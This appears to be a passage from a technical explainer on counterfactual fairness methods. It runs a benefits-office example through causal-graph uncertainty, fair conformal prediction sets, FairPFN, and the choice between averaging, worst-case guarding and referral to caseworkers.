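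Uncertainty about the direction of one causal arrow can produce the disagreement at the benefits office. Suppose the office records the region where each applicant grew up, and that region accounts for 6 points of the 10-point gap, as in an earlier example. If region influences membership, the office should compare people from the same region, and the effect of membership is 4 points. If membership influences region, the effect of membership includes those 6 points and totals 10.

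Zuo and colleagues handle such cases by averaging the unfairness over the possible graphs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, instead aim to limit the worst case. Chikahara (2026) also does this in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*. The method lists the sets of variables that a fair comparison might have to hold constant and penalises the largest unfairness across those sets. The user first groups the variables into clusters, such as everything about education, and the method searches only for arrows between clusters, which takes far fewer statistical tests.

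All these methods assume no hidden common causes. If the office had not recorded region, none of them would have included 4 among the possible effects.

### Returning a set of answers

A predictor can also express uncertainty by returning a set of answers. Conformal prediction adapts any predictor to do this, so that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. It measures the predictor's errors for people whose outcomes are known, finds the margin that covers 90 percent of those errors, and includes every answer within that margin of a new prediction. The guarantee holds on average over people like those used to set the margin, but not for each person or group.

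Suppose the office predicts the weekly payment an applicant needs, in euros, and the predictor returns the recorded score. With a margin of 8, Ana's set runs from 47 to 63. If membership in the group lowers scores by 10, her set would have run from 57 to 73 had she not been a member.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* makes the two sets identical. For each possible answer, it measures the distance from the person's actual and counterfactual predictions, then combines the two distances, ignoring their order. It also uses these combined distances to set the margin. If the method averages the distances and the new margin is also 8, Ana's set runs from 52 to 68 in either world. Using the larger distance instead of the average would keep only answers close to both predictions, and using the smaller would keep answers close to either one.

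The proof requires that U is independent of A and that the record determines U. To test the effect of inaccurate counterfactuals, the researchers added random noise to the latent factors or, for the biographies, to the numbers that represent the text. Disparity here is the share of the two sets' combined range that lies outside their overlap. The fair sets in the table use averaged distances.

| Data | Disparity, ordinary sets | Disparity, fair sets | Disparity, fair sets with noise | Size, ordinary sets | Size, fair sets |
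|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, numerical outcome | 0.71 | 0 | 0.12 | 2.03 | 2.97 |
| Synthetic, ten categories | 0.64 | 0 | 0.26 | 2.03 | 2.54 |
| Law school grades | 0.41 | 0 | 0.03 | 2.85 | 3.11 |
| Professions, from biographies | 0.20 | 0 | 0.11 | 3.31 | 3.49 |

When the researchers added noise, the fair sets still contained the true answer about as often as intended. The method worked very well on the law school data but removed less than half of the disparity in the biographies. The paper calls the increase in set size modest, which is true of the real data, but the sets grew by 46 percent in the first synthetic dataset.

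Random noise is also an easier test than a wrong causal model, because a wrong model's errors all go in the same direction. Suppose the office corrects for an effect of 10 when the true effect is 4. Ana's set still runs from 52 to 68. If she were outside the group, she would have scored 59, the office would have calculated a counterfactual score of 49, and her set would have run from 46 to 62. The disparity is 0.55, worse than the 0.40 she would have had with ordinary sets and the same margin.

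Fair prediction sets do not guarantee fair decisions. The method leaves the underlying prediction as unfair as before, so a caseworker who sees that prediction next to the set can bring the unfairness back. The paper also cites experiments in which prediction sets improved people's decisions, and others in which sets that were equally reliable for each group made those decisions more unequal.

### Methods that take no causal model from the user

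In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) present a neural network that removes the effects of a protected attribute without requiring the user to supply a causal graph or equations. They trained it on data from about 1.5 million randomly generated causal models.

1. Generate a causal model in which nothing causes A, and use it to produce a dataset with a biased outcome.
2. Remove the arrows leaving A and run the model again, which gives each simulated person a fair outcome.
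3. Show the network the biased data and train it to predict the fair outcomes.

An office gives the network a dataset and specifies which column is A. The network then makes its predictions without further training. In effect, it averages over causal models, giving more weight to those that are common in the simulations and fit the data well.

The simulations therefore replace the user's causal model. They assume that there is a single protected attribute, A, that A has two values and no causes, and that the world resembles the generated models. When something does cause A, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier and no longer provides fairness. If two causal models fit the office's data equally well, FairPFN's prediction for Ana depends on how often each kind of model occurred in the simulations, and nobody at the office chose those frequencies.

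On 600 synthetic datasets that matched these assumptions, FairPFN usually kept the average effect of A on its predictions within 0.2 of zero. The largest errors came mainly from datasets with fewer than 250 people. On the law school data, changing a student's race moved the prediction by less than 0.05, and on the Adult census data the largest change was below 0.2. Robertson and colleagues had to assume a causal graph for each dataset to calculate these changes, so an office checking FairPFN would still need a causal model. On the law school data, removing the effect of race also made predictions more strongly correlated with sex.

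*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) lists two other, simpler ways to avoid graphs: removing information about the protected attribute A through adversarial training, and adding counterfactual examples to the training data. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict A while the predictor is trained to prevent this. If this succeeds, it produces demographic parity, which guarantees Ana the same result in both worlds only under the causal assumption that people would keep their rank in the other group. The added examples depend on the causal assumptions of the rule that creates them.

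### Averaging, guarding against the worst, or referring

An office that averages over its models has to be careful what it averages, because averaging their fair rules can produce a rule that is unfair under every model. If the effect is 4, the fair rule with a cut-off of 60 refuses Ana, whose corrected score is 59. If it is 10, the fair rule approves her at 65. Averaging the two rules gives her a 50 percent chance. If she were outside the group, her score would be 59 or 65, depending on the model, and both rules would refuse her at 59 and approve her at 65. Her chance under the averaged rule is therefore wrong by 50 percentage points whichever model is true. Russell and colleagues reject averaging the predictions for this reason, and because a regulator may require a limit on the worst violation.

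Averaging the disparity works better. Suppose the office thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the effect is 10, and it uses the gradual rule with one of three corrections.

| Correction | Disparity if the effect is 4 | Disparity if the effect is 10 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0 | 0.12 | 0.108 |
| 7 points | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.060 |
| 10 points | 0.12 | 0 | 0.012 |

A correction of 10 is best on average across the models, and 7 is best in the worst case. Averaging makes sense if the office can defend its probabilities and a disparity of 0.12 would do little harm. If someone could lose their home because of a wrong decision, or the experts' probabilities are little more than guesses, the office has good reason to prefer 7.

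Guarding against the worst case gives unlikely models as much influence as likely ones. Adding one expert's model in which membership has no effect lowers the best correction to 5 and raises the worst disparity to 0.10. The office should therefore record which models it excluded and why. The bounds described earlier, which Rho and colleagues and others calculate, don't require a hand-picked list of models, but they may be too wide to guide a decision.

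The office could also refer a case to a caseworker when the models disagree. With ordinary cut-offs, they disagree about members of the disadvantaged group who score from 50 to 55. They never disagree about anyone outside the group, because those scores need no correction. Only group members would then have to wait for a caseworker, so the referrals would themselves be unfair.

The office can reduce this problem by referring everyone whose corrected score, X + 7A, is at least 57 but below 63. This includes the same group members and people outside the group who score from 57 to 62. Changing someone's group can then no longer turn a refusal directly into an approval. But the office still refers Ana, whom it would have approved immediately under the 10-point model if she were outside the group. Fair conformal sets would remove this remaining difference if the office referred every case whose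 set contained more than one decision, but only if the office's counterfactuals were right.

Referral helps only if the caseworker can learn something not in the record, for instance by asking Ana's former employers about the gap in her work history. Otherwise the caseworker is just choosing among the same models. The office also has to audit these decisions, because DUO's staff greatly increased the disparity already in its scores when they chose whom to check.

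When there are many candidate graphs, an office can choose which cases to refer by measuring how much each person's counterfactual prediction varies between graphs. Valério and colleagues calculate this variation for every individual. In their synthetic test with logistic regression, it was typically about 11 percentage points without expert restrictions and 2 points once the expert said that A comes first. It fell to 1 point under the mistaken restriction that had caused an unfair classifier to pass their audit, so an office using that restriction would have referred almost nobody. The office could guard against this by also sending caseworkers a random sample of the cases whose predictions vary little.
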